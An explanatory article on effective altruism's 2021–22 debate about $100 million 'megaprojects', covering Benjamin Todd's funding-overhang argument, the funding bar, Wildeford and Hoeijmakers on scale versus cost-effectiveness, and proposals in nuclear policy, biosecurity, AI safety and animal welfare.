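# Megaprojects: effective altruism's search for $100 million projects, 2021–22

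## Where the call for $100 million projects came from

In effective altruism, a megaproject is a project that could cost-effectively spend $100 million or more a year. The term caught on in August 2021, when Benjamin Todd, chief executive of the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, wrote on Twitter that the movement needed more megaprojects. The movement's wealthiest donors had become far richer within a few years, and the organisations they supported had not grown as quickly.

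Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to work out how to help others the most. Its members work on global health, animal welfare and preventing catastrophes. Many accept longtermism, the view that improving the long-run future, for instance by preventing human extinction, is a key moral priority. In 2021 most of the movement's money came from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife Cari Tuna, who give through their foundation, Good Ventures. A separate organisation, Open Philanthropy, found and recommended the grants. It began as a project within the charity evaluator GiveWell, according to GiveWell's blog, and took the name Coefficient Giving in November 2025. By then it had helped the couple give away more than $4 billion (Coefficient Giving, 2025). The second large fortune belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the crypto exchange FTX.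 Fortune's *FTX bankruptcy puts charitable donations in doubt* (2022) called him the best-known proponent of effective altruism.

Todd had used the word "megaprojects" shortly before, in a comment on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, saying he was more excited about finding people who could run projects of $100 million a year than about seeing more non-profits in the range of $1 million to $10 million. He made the case at more length in the Twitter thread of 5 August. Todd (2021), in *Effective altruism needs more 'megaprojects'*, observed that most EA projects could spend about $10 million a year well, and argued that a few very large ones might do more good in total even if each dollar achieved somewhat less. He thought the movement had enough money but needed more people to lead such projects and more and better ideas for them. He also found it striking that the biggest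 EA organisations from before 2015, including GiveWell and 80,000 Hours, were still among the biggest.

The next day Nathan Young asked on the EA Forum which EA projects could grow into megaprojects. He got more than 50 answers, including proposals to replace a foundation that was leaving nuclear policy and to take over private prisons.

### What counts as a megaproject

The forum soon had a tag for the subject, and EA Forum's *Megaprojects* defines them as "projects that could deploy $100 million or more in funding per year". Todd's definition, in a talk that October, also required that the project be able to do this cost-effectively, meaning with enough good done per dollar. This condition matters because almost any organisation can spend $100 million. The hard part is scalability, which is how much money a project can absorb before its cost-effectiveness drops below what a funder will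 accept.

The $100 million figure describes the size a project might reach, and the project may start very small. Young added a note to his question saying that he did not mean projects planned from the start to cost $100 million. Some readers were still unsure what period the figure covered. One, who had proposed an organisation of expert forecasters, asked whether it was a yearly budget or a lifetime total, and Young replied that it was yearly. Two existing funding efforts were far below $100 million a year. The MacArthur Foundation had made more than $100 million of nuclear grants since 2015, but one reader put this at about $20 million a year. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a policy research centre launched with EA money, had $55 million for its first five years, or $11 million a year.

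Academics use "megaproject" to mean something else. *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why* (Flyvbjerg, 2014) defines megaprojects as large, complex ventures that typically cost $1 billion or more in total and take many years to develop and build, such as airports, dams and high-speed railways. *Most research/advocacy charities are not scalable* (Kirsten, 2021), a reply to Todd posted two days after his thread, noted that the technical definition had nothing to do with what Todd meant.

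The two senses are closer in money terms than they look. One reader of Young's question calculated that $100 million a year for ever, discounted at 8%, is worth $1.25 billion today ($100 million divided by 0.08), which is above the academic threshold. The projects differ more in how they come about. Flyvbjerg describes ventures that commit early to one design and then find it hard to back out, and reports that nine in ten run over budget. Another reader cited that field's poor record as a reason to start small and scale up what worked, which is roughly what Young had in mind.

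### The funding overhang

Todd called for $100 million projects because he thought EA had what he called a funding overhang, meaning more committed money than the available people and projects could spend well. He first argued this in 2015. For a few years afterwards he wondered whether the number of people was catching up, since no new donor on the scale of Good Ventures had appeared. Then technology shares and cryptocurrencies rose sharply, and FTX made its founders rich. In July 2021, in 80,000 Hours' *Is effective altruism growing?*, he added up what donors had committed to EA causes and got $46.1 billion.

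| Donors | $ billion | How Todd got the figure |
|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures and Open Philanthropy | 22.5 | 90% of Moskovitz's estimated $25 billion |
| FTX team | 16.5 | Mostly Bankman-Fried's estimated $16.2 billion |
| Other GiveWell donors | 3.3 | Present value of $100 million a year |
| Other cryptocurrency donors | 2.0 | Rough guess, possibly far too low |
| Founders Pledge (company founders) | 0.8 | 25% of $3.1 billion pledged |
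| Giving What We Can (pledgers of income) | 0.5 | $2.3 billion pledged, assuming 80% drop out |
| Other medium-sized donors | 0.5 | Guess |
| **Total** | **46.1** | |

The first two rows make up 85% of the total. Todd estimated the 2015 total at about $10 billion, so the pool had grown more than fourfold. He thought much of that growth had come in the previous year or two.

Todd wrote that he had made most of these estimates off the top of his head and that the total could easily be wrong by $10 billion. He based the FTX figure on a private funding round that same month, in which investors valued the company at $18 billion. He warned that this value could easily fall 80% in a market crash, or if a competitor displaced the exchange. The founders also could not have sold much of their stake without crashing the price. A separate tally, *Overall Open Philanthropy funding*, estimates that EA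 wealth peaked at close to $50 billion in mid-2022. It too relies on a press estimate of Bankman-Fried's fortune, so it is a weak check on Todd's number.

Todd compared this money with spending of about $420 million a year, roughly 1% of the total. About 60% of that spending went through Open Philanthropy, which had deliberately kept its grants at $200 million to $300 million a year since 2017 while it reviewed its progress and hired staff. The FTX founders were giving only millions. Yet when organisers polled leading figures in the movement in 2020, the median answer was that EA should give away 3% of its capital each year, or nearly $1.4 billion of the $46.1 billion. Moskovitz and Tuna also wanted to give away all their money within their lifetimes, which Todd estimated would alone soon require about $1 billion a year.

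The movement's membership had grown more slowly than its funding. Todd estimated that it had about 7,400 active members, of whom some 2,600 were strongly committed. These figures were scaled up from the number of respondents to the movement's annual survey who described themselves as engaged, using an estimated response rate. He thought membership had been growing by 10% to 20% a year, but said it might not have grown in 2020.

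He illustrated how the two trends combined using what he called "semi-made-up numbers". Suppose that in 2015 the movement had $10 billion and 2,500 people. Spending 2% a year, a rate low enough to leave the capital intact, would provide $200 million. If EA donors employed 30% of the people, or 750, at $100,000 each, that would cost $75 million and leave $125 million. With $50 billion and 7,500 people in 2021, the same assumptions would provide $1 billion and cost $225 million, leaving $775 million. The money would have grown fivefold and the number of people threefold, but the surplus would have grown more than sixfold.

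Using up $775 million would take 78 new organisations spending $10 million a year, each with its own founder, or eight spending $100 million a year. If capable leaders are the scarce resource, the second route looks easier, provided that someone can find eight such projects and that running one is not ten times as hard as running a smaller one.

The $775 million is highly uncertain, though a surplus would remain even after the fall in FTX's value that Todd warned about. An 80% fall in the FTX row would have cut the total to about $33 billion, and spending 2% of that would still provide some $660 million a year, nearly three times the wage bill. A higher rate of spending makes the surplus larger, and Todd noted that donors who meant to use up their capital over 30 years could spend 3% to 4% a year. But in October he said that his figures could easily be out by a factor of five in either direction.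 If the total were a fifth as large, spending 2% would provide about $185 million a year, less than the wage bill, and there would be no overhang.

The sum's omissions matter more than its error bars. It counts only the pay of the movement's own members and nothing for bednets, laboratories or academics outside EA, all of which can absorb money without the movement recruiting anyone. It therefore measures a shortage of EA people to spend the money on, which is narrower than a shortage of good uses for it. Todd acknowledged this, writing that donors could invest the surplus or use it to hire outsiders, and that the real loss would be opportunities best suited to people who shared the EA outlook. He also confined the claim mostly to longtermist causes and to "meta" work, which builds up the movement itself. He thought an overhang was much less obvious in global health, where established charities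 can hire ordinary professionals.

Todd's second method compared the roughly $50 billion with the value of members' future work. He valued each member's work at $50,000 to $500,000 a year for 20 more years, or $1 million to $10 million in total. For 7,400 members, that comes to between $7.4 billion and $74 billion. His central guess was $20 billion, well below the $50 billion, but the top of his range was well above it, so the comparison is weak evidence of which was larger.

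For readers choosing a career, this meant that EA needed researchers to think of large projects, managers to run them and grantmakers to vet them. Todd wrote that he would typically value one good person in such a role more than a donor giving $3 million a year, and often more than one giving $10 million a year. He expected the overhang to last at least another five years, though he thought a short-term crash in technology shares and cryptocurrencies was fairly likely.

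### Todd's correction and the funding bar

People trying to start projects did not find money plentiful. Under Kirsten's post, one commenter wrote that EA founders act as if money is scarce because, in their experience, it is hard to get. Another asked why the EA Infrastructure Fund, which pays for movement-building, seemed to have only about $65,000 available if the movement was so rich. The fund's chair replied that the website was wrong and the true figure was at least $290,000, later revised to $444,000. Todd answered that some gaps would exist even with a big overhang.

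By October 2021 he had decided that the phrase "funding overhang" was part of the problem. In a talk at EA Global in London that month, published by 80,000 Hours as *The growth of effective altruism*, he said the phrase had made funding sound easy to get, when it was not. He said he had caused similar confusion before by calling the movement "talent constrained", which made jobs sound easy to get. He now preferred to say that plenty of money was available for any project that could clear the funding bar, and that the bar was very high.

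The funding bar is the lowest cost-effectiveness at which a funder will still pay for a project. Todd explained it using GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to people in poverty. Cash transfers could absorb billions of dollars and do a great deal of good, but donors were waiting for something more cost-effective. In global development, Todd said, the bar was closer to the level of the Against Malaria Foundation, a bednet charity that GiveWell estimated to be 15 times as cost-effective as GiveDirectly. On those numbers, a charity five times as cost-effective as cash transfers would reach only about a third of the bar. Todd added that a new charity might need to aim for ten times the bar, since its cost-effectiveness would probably decline over time.

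The same comparison shows how much the donors hoped to gain by waiting. If GiveWell's estimate is right, $100 million spent as cost-effectively as at the bednet charity does as much good as $1.5 billion in cash transfers. But the donors would gain this only if they found enough projects of that quality, and in 2021 nobody had a list of them.

Longtermist projects had no such benchmark. Todd offered green energy research as the fallback that could absorb almost any amount of money, since the world already spent $35 billion a year on it, and said funders hoped to find projects ten or more times as effective. He could describe the bar only loosely, as a reasonable shot at doing something useful about risks from AI or engineered pandemics. In August, a commenter on Kirsten's post had complained that founders could not tell whether a project worth scaling should look like a good climate intervention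 or like a contender for the most important work in AI alignment. This vagueness also affects the definition of a megaproject, because without a clear bar nobody can say with much confidence that an organisation would spend $100 million a year cost-effectively.

Todd ended the talk by saying that the movement was spending about $400 million a year and needed to get above $1 billion. To do that, it had to either grow enormously or set up projects that could use far more money and still meet the bar. He mentioned a few ideas in circulation, including a worldwide screening system for new pathogens, but said he did not know what the megaprojects should be.

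People kept using the phrase "funding overhang" after his correction. In the summer of 2022 he was still arguing against it, in a post that *Monthly Overload of EA* (2022) lists as "Let's stop saying 'funding overhang'". The same issue lists a reply in which the researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt defends what he meant by the term, and reports that GiveWell no longer expected to have enough money for all the cost-effective opportunities it would find.

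## The argument over scale and cost-effectiveness

Effective altruists had long ranked charities by the good they do per dollar. Todd's call for $100 million projects departed from that practice, because he would accept less good per dollar from a project that could spend far more. Over the following year, people on the EA Forum tried to work out when larger scale justifies lower cost-effectiveness.

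### The case for scale

In his Twitter thread, Todd argued that three megaprojects would do more good than ten medium-sized projects even if they were one-third less cost-effective. The ten medium projects would spend $10 million a year each, or $100 million in total. The three megaprojects would spend $300 million, which at two-thirds of the cost-effectiveness is equivalent to $200 million spent on medium projects, so they would do twice as much good. He also expected large projects to have useful side effects, such as training staff and making more people aware of the work.

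The calculation leaves out other uses of the money. The megaprojects use $200 million a year more than the medium ones, so the comparison is fair only if that extra money would otherwise have done very little. This assumption did not seem strange in August 2021, because donors were spending so little of the money they had committed.

Todd applied the same idea to founders in a comment under *Most research/advocacy charities are not scalable*, writing that they should aim for "something like cost-effectiveness x scale". Multiplying good per dollar by dollars gives total good, and when a reader asked whether he just meant total impact, Todd said he basically did, though he called the model incomplete. He thought EA people leaned too far towards cost-effectiveness because they reasoned like a donor deciding where to give one more dollar, while a founder is choosing what a whole organisation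 will become. But a project could still do well by his rule at a much smaller scale. He thought research and advocacy groups could often be ten times as cost-effective as big physical projects, so a research group spending $10 million might do as much good as a physical project spending $100 million.

In *Why and how to be excited about megaprojects*, Aird (2022) shared the enthusiasm but worried that it focused on the size of a project's inputs rather than its impact. He argued that nobody should want to spend $100 million for its own sake. He named 80,000 Hours, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* as far smaller efforts whose expected impact might have justified spending on that scale, and thought it even better to achieve that impact for less money.

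Aird nevertheless wanted people to look for large projects. He argued that many worthwhile projects are expensive, and that good ones were probably still available because the movement's focus on efficiency had led it to avoid them. People also learn to run large projects by running them. He saw both efficiency and size as rough guides to total impact, and thought efficiency was becoming a somewhat less useful one as the movement gained money, people and influence.

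One reader thought this was overcomplicated, since impact equals cost-effectiveness times cost, and doubling either has the same result. Aird replied that doubling impact by doubling the cost means spending twice as much. If 80,000 Hours either doubled its staff at the same impact per person or kept its staff and doubled each person's impact, its output would be the same, but the second option would leave the extra people free to work elsewhere. Todd's rule has the same weakness, because it treats the two factors as interchangeable. Aird guessed that at least a few megaprojects could be as efficient as the movement's best existing organisations, but admitted that he had hardly thought about it.

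### Wildeford's $2 billion example

The best-known argument for scale began as a comment on Aird's post. Wildeford (2022), in *In current EA, scalability matters*, expanded it that March. He worked at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, but was giving his own view. The movement of 2010 to 2014, he wrote, had looked for the best return per dollar because it had few dollars. Now that it had billions, it should treat cost-effectiveness as a threshold and put more weight on how much money a project could use. He imagined a world with four places to put money:

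| Project | Cost | Units of impact | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | $100,000, once only | 1,000 | $100 |
| Beta | $100 million, once only | 200,000 | $500 |
| Gamma | $1 billion, once only | 300,000 | $3,333 |
| GiveDeltaly | Any amount | 1 for every $2,000 | $2,000 |

A fifth option, Research, costs $200,000 and creates one new opportunity on the same terms as any of the four. Nobody would fund Gamma, because GiveDeltaly does more good with the same billion. Everyone would fund Alpha first, because it is the most cost-effective. They disagree over what to look for next.

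With a budget of $2 billion, the movement would fund Alpha and Beta, pay for Research once, fund whatever Research finds, and give the rest to GiveDeltaly. If that is a second Beta, $1,799.7 million remains for GiveDeltaly, which buys 899,850 units. Alpha adds 1,000 and the two Betas add 400,000, for a total of 1,300,850. If it is a second Alpha, $1,899.6 million remains, which buys 949,800 units. The two Alphas add 2,000 and Beta adds 200,000, for a total of 1,151,800.

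Wildeford's post gives the first total as 1,350,350, which is 49,500 too high. The error doesn't change his conclusion, because the second Beta still comes out ahead by 149,050 units, even though each of its units costs five times as much as one of Alpha's.

He accepted one commenter's amendment that a project needs to be scalable at an advanced stage but not at the start. A small pilot can be worth running for what it teaches, even if its methods would be too expensive to keep using as it grew.

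### The value above the bar

Six days after the post appeared, Sjir Hoeijmakers, later chief executive of Giving What We Can, objected in a comment that scalability mattered no more than it ever had. He valued a new funding opportunity like this:

Value added = (average cost-effectiveness − funding bar) × money the opportunity can absorb

The subtraction is needed because the money would otherwise have gone to something at the bar, so only the improvement over that counts. In the example, GiveDeltaly sets the bar. Beta's $100 million would have bought 50,000 units there, so funding Beta adds 150,000. Alpha's $100,000 would have bought 50, so funding Alpha adds 950. Gamma's $1 billion would have bought 500,000, so funding Gamma loses 200,000. Beta adds 149,050 more units than Alpha, which equals the gap between the two totals above.

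Other readers of Wildeford's post suggested picturing each project as a rectangle, with its cost as the width and its cost-effectiveness as the height, and drawing a horizontal line for the bar. The rectangle's area is the project's total impact, while Hoeijmakers's formula measures only the area above the line.

Todd's rule for founders multiplies cost-effectiveness by scale. Gamma comes first on this measure, with 300,000 units, though funding it does less good than giving the money to GiveDeltaly. A commenter called Lukas had already suggested subtracting the opportunity cost, in a comment on *Most research/advocacy charities are not scalable*, and Todd agreed. If the alternative use of the money is worth almost nothing, the two methods give nearly the same answer.

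The same correction changes the comparison of three megaprojects with ten medium ones. Choosing the medium projects leaves $200 million for other grants. If grants at the funding bar do half as much good per dollar as the medium projects, those grants and the ten medium projects would together do exactly as much good as the three megaprojects. A higher bar would favor the medium projects, so Todd's case for the megaprojects holds only if the bar is lower.

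The formula includes size regardless of how much money the movement has, but Hoeijmakers thought that more money had lowered the bar, so that some very large projects now cleared it. In *Let's stop saying 'funding overhang'*, Todd (2022) later estimated that GiveWell's bar was about ten times the cost-effectiveness of cash transfers around 2015, fell to seven times in 2021 and rose to eight in 2022. For longtermist work, he guessed that the bar might have gone from 10 units to 2 and back up to 3.

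These guesses can be combined with Wildeford's invented projects. If GiveDeltaly stands for the longtermist bar at its lowest, the bar in 2015 was five times as high, or one unit for every $400. The units gained or lost by funding each project are then:

| Project | 2015 ($400 a unit) | Low point ($2,000 a unit) | July 2022 ($1,333 a unit) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | +750 | +950 | +925 |
| Beta | −50,000 | +150,000 | +125,000 |
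| Gamma | −2,200,000 | −200,000 | −450,000 |

Beta goes from a bad buy to an excellent one even though the project itself hasn't changed. On GiveWell's figures, though, the 2015 bar would have been only about $1,400 a unit, so Beta would have been worth funding all along. The argument that new wealth made large projects worthwhile is therefore much stronger for longtermism, where the numbers are guesses, than for global health, where GiveWell had estimated them.

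### Whether research time is scarce

Hoeijmakers also rejected the choice between a second Alpha and a second Beta. A movement with $2 billion can pay for Research twice and fund both, for a total of 1,301,700 units. He would keep looking for Alphas until none were left, and only then look for Betas.

At Wildeford's prices, finding and funding new Alphas produces many more units than looking only for new Betas. A new Alpha costs $300,000 including the search, or $300 a unit, while a new Beta costs $501 a unit. Once the movement has funded the original Alpha and Beta, spending the rest of its money on new Alphas would bring the total to about 6.5 million units, compared with about 3.8 million if it looked only for Betas.

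The first plan, however, takes 6,333 rounds of Research and 6,333 new projects, while the second takes 18 of each. Todd had counted only about 2,600 strongly committed people in the whole movement. Hoeijmakers allowed for this constraint, writing that the choice between Alpha and Beta could be real if there were a very tight bottleneck on research, which "might in fact be the case currently". His dispute with Wildeford was therefore mostly about how to describe the situation.

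A commenter with the username Ardenlk gave an account that fits both views. Cost-effectiveness was "still king", but spending a dollar now meant giving up less than before, while using an hour of someone's work meant giving up more by comparison. Small projects require hidden labour, since someone has to find another as soon as the first can't use more money. In Wildeford's example, looking for Alphas is as cost-effective as looking for Betas when a round of Research costs about $402,000, roughly twice his figure. Above that price, Betas are cheaper per unit.

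Todd valued a good researcher or grantmaker at $3 million a year, which makes just seven weeks of that person's time worth more than $402,000. One reader of Aird's post suggested counting *Superintelligence* as a megaproject because Bostrom's time was so valuable, but Aird preferred to keep the word for projects that spend a lot of money.

Wildeford's example leaves out the skilled people that large projects also need. A Beta does as much good as 200 Alphas, so it saves labour only if it needs fewer of these scarce people than 200 Alphas would. That seems likely for a factory or a bednet programme, but much less likely for a research institute whose staff all need to share the movement's outlook.

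The evidence that labour was the tighter constraint came mainly from people's impressions. *What I mean by "funding overhang"* (Cotton-Barratt, 2022) describes a flow of people willing to do projects, a flow of money available to fund them, and some process that matches the two. When the flows are roughly balanced, more of either has some effect. In comments under Todd's post, Cotton-Barratt judged that longtermist EA had been far from balance for three years and that some key work was "barely funding constrained at all". Aird's impression was that the movement had something of a surplus of untested people but still lacked enough vetted and trained ones.

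### Where the longtermist bar lies

Beta stops being worth funding once the bar reaches $500 a unit, four times GiveDeltaly's level. A factor of four is small compared with the uncertainty about real bars. In August 2021 a commenter on *Most research/advocacy charities are not scalable* estimated that uncertainty as roughly tenfold in global health, a hundredfold for corporate animal welfare campaigns, and close to infinite in longtermism. The commenter suspected that people unsure what standard to aim for often defaulted to the highest-quality work they could do, and so overestimated the value of the movement's last dollar. If so, the true bar was lower than founders assumed, and more large projects would clear it.

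Another commenter in that exchange proposed using the last dollar that Open Philanthropy would spend on longtermist work, including the investment returns it would earn before then, but conceded that this was extremely uncertain. Carbon offsets could serve as a lower bound, since they could absorb huge sums and probably reduce existential risk a little.

Wildeford made the more radical suggestion that longtermist funders should also pay for a great deal of global health and animal welfare work. He argued that there were too few longtermist projects to use up the money, and that this work would clear any plausible bar for cost-effectiveness. Funding it would give longtermists something measurable to compare their projects with, but only if they could say how many bednets a small cut in the risk of extinction is worth. He noted that opportunities were limited even in global health, where GiveWell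 had so far found only $400 million worth that were at least eight times as good as cash transfers.

In comments under Todd's post, Cotton-Barratt said he would accept people valuing a marginal $1 million at 100 "nanodooms" averted, a nanodoom presumably being a one-in-a-billion chance of existential catastrophe. At that rate, a longtermist megaproject would have to lower the probability of catastrophe by one in 100,000 for every $100 million it spent. Nobody can observe whether a project has done that, so a founder and a funder who disagree about it can't use results to resolve the disagreement.

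Todd thought the uncertainties were so large that a twofold change in the bar would seldom alter a decision. A fivefold or tenfold change could, which was why he had wanted people to know how far the bar had dropped since 2015.

### Spending now or waiting

The $2 billion example assumes that the movement spends everything at once. Even in the better plan, 90% of the money goes to GiveDeltaly, which is a quarter as cost-effective as Beta. Wildeford conceded in a footnote that saving some of the money while research continued would probably do more good, and said he had left this out for simplicity. Hoeijmakers thought this was the obvious alternative, and that funders who cannot find enough projects above the bar should invest the money and keep looking.

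Todd's definition of the bar already includes this choice. Ideally, he wrote, funders would rank every opportunity that will arise over the coming decades by cost-effectiveness and fund them in that order until the money runs out. The last grant funded sets the bar. A project needing $100 million this year is therefore competing with projects nobody has thought of yet.

Waiting has risks. Hoeijmakers mentioned that donors' values may drift and their money may be expropriated, and he made an exception for opportunities that will not last. Markets can also fall. A commenter under Todd's post said that Open Philanthropy's assets were down about 40% by July 2022. In the example, waiting would still do more good after a 40% loss, because the remaining 60% spent on Betas does 2.4 times as much good as the full amount given to GiveDeltaly. Todd had warned that FTX's value could easily fall by 80%.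 After a loss that large, the remaining money spent on Betas would do only 80% as much good as the full amount given to GiveDeltaly.

Cotton-Barratt distinguished between how much extra work another dollar would produce right now and how much the dollar is worth all things considered. The phrase "funding overhang" tends to merge the two. He was happy for people to round the first down to zero for some longtermist work, but firmly against doing so for the second, since funders can keep a dollar until someone has a use for it. But saving money does not produce better proposals. Hoeijmakers planned to wait and keep looking, but the search would use more of the research time that he thought might already be scarce.

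## What was proposed, and whether it could absorb the money

Between August 2021 and June 2022, forum users drew up several long lists of possible megaprojects. The first were answers to Young's question, few of which included a budget. In December, Grimm, Hobbhahn and colleagues (2021) added some twenty ideas in *EA megaprojects continued*, warning that not all of them would beat cash transfers or clean energy research. Lists for biosecurity and animal welfare followed in January and June 2022. When people worked out the costs, many ideas turned out to need either far less than $100 million a year or one large payment at the start.

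### Nuclear policy

One of Young's readers thought that replacing the MacArthur Foundation was the most "shovel-ready" idea, because a new funder could hire its staff and take over its list of grantees. But MacArthur had given only about $15 million a year between 2014 and 2020, out of roughly $47 million a year from all private donors in the field, according to *The Changing Landscape of Nuclear Security Philanthropy* (Toma 2022). A project spending $100 million a year would have spent about twice as much as all those donors combined. Toma, who had long worked with nuclear funders, expected MacArthur's exit to leave a gap of only about $5 million a year after 2023. She thought the field needed much more than that, but she was unsure how well existing organisations could absorb a large increase in funding.

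The Arms Control Association's *'A Blow' to Efforts to Reduce Nuclear Risks* (2021) reports that MacArthur left the field because its board no longer saw a way to meet the foundation's 2015 goal of ending the production of weapons-usable nuclear material and eliminating the stockpiles by 2025. Some readers took the departure as evidence that the work was not cost-effective, but missing such an ambitious goal is weak evidence of that. The association had a budget of $1.6 million, a quarter of it from MacArthur. A funder would need more than 60 organisations of that size to spend $100 million a year.

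Longview Philanthropy, which advises donors and makes grants, took up the idea on a smaller scale. In *New Nuclear Security Grantmaking Programme at Longview Philanthropy*, it described plans to give up to $10 million at first, and more if it found strong opportunities. In a December 2022 update, the month after FTX collapsed, Longview said the amount was uncertain while it looked for new funders.

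In 2025 Longview, Founders Pledge and two other funders formed a consortium because they thought most promising nuclear projects cost more than any one of them could pay, according to Founders Pledge's *GCR Fund Impact Report 2025*. The consortium's first call for proposals drew nearly 500 applications. The members chose 12 projects and gave them $5.44 million in total, according to Carnegie Corporation of New York's *Consortium to Reduce Nuclear Dangers Announces First Round of Grant Awards* (2026). Carnegie, one of the four founders, announced its own grants the same day in *$8.2 Million in Grants to Reduce Nuclear Dangers* (2026). At the consortium's average of about $450,000 a project, spending $100 million a year would take about 220 grants.

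The consortium's round drew promising proposals totaling more than $68 million, over 12 times what its members awarded, according to Longview Philanthropy's *Nuclear Weapons Policy Fund*. "Promising" is a looser standard than Todd's funding bar, so these proposals do not prove that the field could have spent $68 million well. Still, although Todd had worried in 2021 that donors could not find enough projects, by 2026 nuclear funders were turning down projects they liked because they lacked the money.

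### Detecting and surviving pandemics

Several of Young's readers suggested a system for detecting new diseases early. It would sequence all the genetic material in sewage or in samples from travellers, which could reveal pathogens that nobody was looking for. One reader thought $100 million would launch a pilot of a proposed Nucleic Acid Observatory in five to ten US states. Grimm and colleagues reported that a system covering every US port of entry would cost $700 million to set up and another $700 million a year, and estimated that $100 million would cover only one to three coastal states.

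The next month, Snyder-Beattie and Alley proposed a much cheaper design in *Concrete Biosecurity Projects (some of which could be big)* (2022), with a small team collecting samples from volunteer travellers around the world. They thought that even 100 random samples a day could make a big difference in some scenarios, and that the right team could do the work for less than $50 million a year. The highest cost estimate was therefore at least 14 times the lowest, and a funder choosing between them would need to know how much extra warning the larger system would provide. One commenter knew of only one person modelling how well the different approaches would work. The observatory went ahead, and in June 2022 a new recruit announced on the forum that they were leaving Google to join it.

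Refuges were harder to cost. These are sealed shelters meant to keep a group of people alive through a catastrophe that kills most of those outside. The forum user who suggested them first thought $100 million a year might pay for very good ones, but on reflection decided that even a minimal version would cost more than $1 billion, mostly for digging and building bunkers with their own nuclear power plants. One specification was for a refuge with room for more than 100 people, supplies for more than 30 years and over 5,000 frozen embryos. Running costs would be well under $100 million a year, so such a refuge would be a megaproject in the academic sense but not in Todd's.

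Snyder-Beattie and Alley wanted teams to take turns living in a refuge, so that some part of humanity would always be in quarantine. They compared this to a settlement on Mars, and argued that the same infrastructure would provide almost as much protection on Earth for much less money. They estimated that each bunker would cost $100 million to $300 million, based on what they called a shallow investigation by someone with no expertise in logistics.

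The EA Forum tag for megaprojects lists the launch of a bioweapons shelter project in June 2022 and a weekend meeting on shelters that August. By December 2024, forum users were discussing much cheaper shelters to protect people from mirror bacteria. These are hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules, which human immune systems might fail to recognise. One post estimated that the materials for such a shelter could cost as little as $10,000 a person. A billion-dollar refuge for 100 people would cost $10 million a person, a thousand times as much, though it would also have to keep its occupants alive for decades.

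*10 big projects for reducing bio x risk*, a more recent list by a member of Coefficient Giving's biosecurity team, proposes an even cheaper approach. The project would produce tested instructions that let ordinary households turn a bedroom into a cleanroom using fans, filters and tape. In rough trials with just tape and towels, the author's colleagues cut the hardest-to-filter particles about thirtyfold. The goal is a thousandfold reduction in airborne particles, lasting at least a week.

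Protective equipment may be better able to absorb large sums. Snyder-Beattie and Alley imagined a protective suit so cheap and comfortable that the US government would buy 100 million of them for its emergency stockpile. Grimm and colleagues had rated stockpiling among their less effective ideas, since some countries already had stockpiles and maintaining them takes a lot of work. Coefficient Giving has since funded ProEquip, a group trying to stockpile and distribute enough equipment for essential workers in the United States. *10 big projects* suggests that private donors may be able to pay for stockpiles on that scale.

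The shortage of people has persisted. In 2022 Snyder-Beattie and Alley wrote that executive talent might be the biggest constraint on their projects. According to the newer list, only about 160 people in the world work full-time on reducing existential risk from pathogens, and the field is especially short of people who can take charge of a project and finish it.

### AI safety

Snyder-Beattie and Alley thought that, for longtermists, AI might be 10 to 100 times as important as biosecurity. But a commenter on their post regretted that AI had no comparable list of large and clearly beneficial projects, which the commenter thought was partly because AI was a more confusing problem. The people who answered Young offered some ideas for AI but no detailed plans.

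One proposal was to offer $100 million a year in prizes for interpretability research, which tries to work out what is happening inside an AI model. Judges would reward progress towards reading the goals of a human-level AI directly. A prize fund can be any size, so the proposal met the $100 million mark automatically, but how much good the money did would depend on how many researchers could produce work worth rewarding. The person who proposed this also suggested buying $100 million a year of certificates for good deeds already done. Another reader objected that this could reward reckless projects that happened to turn out well, unless buyers also considered the harm that could have happened but didn't.

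Another idea was to improve computer security at organisations handling dangerous research. One reader proposed designing an entire secure system from the chips upwards. The budget covered ten designers each for hardware, operating systems and compilers, at $500,000 a year per person, and 50 other staff at $300,000 each. This came to $30 million a year, so $100 million would last just over three years, and even this generous budget fell well short of a megaproject. Others doubted that the system would work, because large companies could save or earn huge sums from something similar and had not managed to build it. The reader who proposed it also reported that every security specialist they knew thought no feasible spending would keep out a determined attempt by a major government.

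The proposal that grew the most was alignment research, which tries to make large AI models do what people intend. The reader who suggested it thought it could use $100 million or more, especially if researchers trained their own models, and noted that the new company Anthropic seemed to be planning this. Anthropic is now a leading AI developer and spends far more than $100 million a year, but it sells access to its models, and much of its spending goes on making them more capable. Its growth therefore does not show that donors could have spent such sums on alignment research alone.

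### Prisons, coal mines and chickens

Some proposals were much further from the movement's usual work. One reader suggested taking over the US private prison system, because a single large owner could improve conditions and might make a profit. The reader admitted that regulation could make this impractical and that running prisons was far outside EA's competence. Another proposed cloning the mathematician John von Neumann, which would be illegal almost everywhere.

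Grimm and colleagues included a suggestion by the philosopher William MacAskill to buy a coal mine and leave the coal in the ground, partly so that survivors of a global catastrophe would have an easy source of energy. A lease might cost as little as $7.8 million, but it would come with a target for extracting coal, so leaving the mine idle would cost much more.

They also proposed copying institutions that already spend at the right scale. Germany's Max Planck Society runs 86 research institutes on €2.5 billion a year, or about €29 million each, so an EA version with three to five institutes would cost roughly €87 million to €145 million a year. But they suspected that a large think tank would be limited mainly by a lack of trusted senior people. In a comment on the list, EA Funds, which makes small grants for the movement, offered $30,000 to $500,000 for pilot versions.

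Animal welfare was too small a field for $100 million projects. *Megaprojects for animals* (2022) estimates that "effective animal advocacy" spent about $40 million a year in total, and suggests $10 million as a more realistic threshold. The largest groups had budgets of $10 million to $20 million and 50 to 100 staff each. Growing one into a $100 million organisation would probably take about ten times as many people.

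Subsidies could easily use up the money, but to little effect. According to the same list, $100 million could bring the price of one company's plant-based meat down from $7.70 a kilogram to $1.50, the wholesale price of chicken. That would pay for about 16,000 tonnes, or about one part in 8,000 of the 127 million tonnes of poultry the world produces each year. Campaigns to make companies stop using caged hens had cost less than $40 million and committed the industry to changes that it said would cost $4 billion to $10 billion. If the industry's figures are right, paying for those changes directly would have cost at least 100 times as much as the campaigns.

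### How many people $100 million would need

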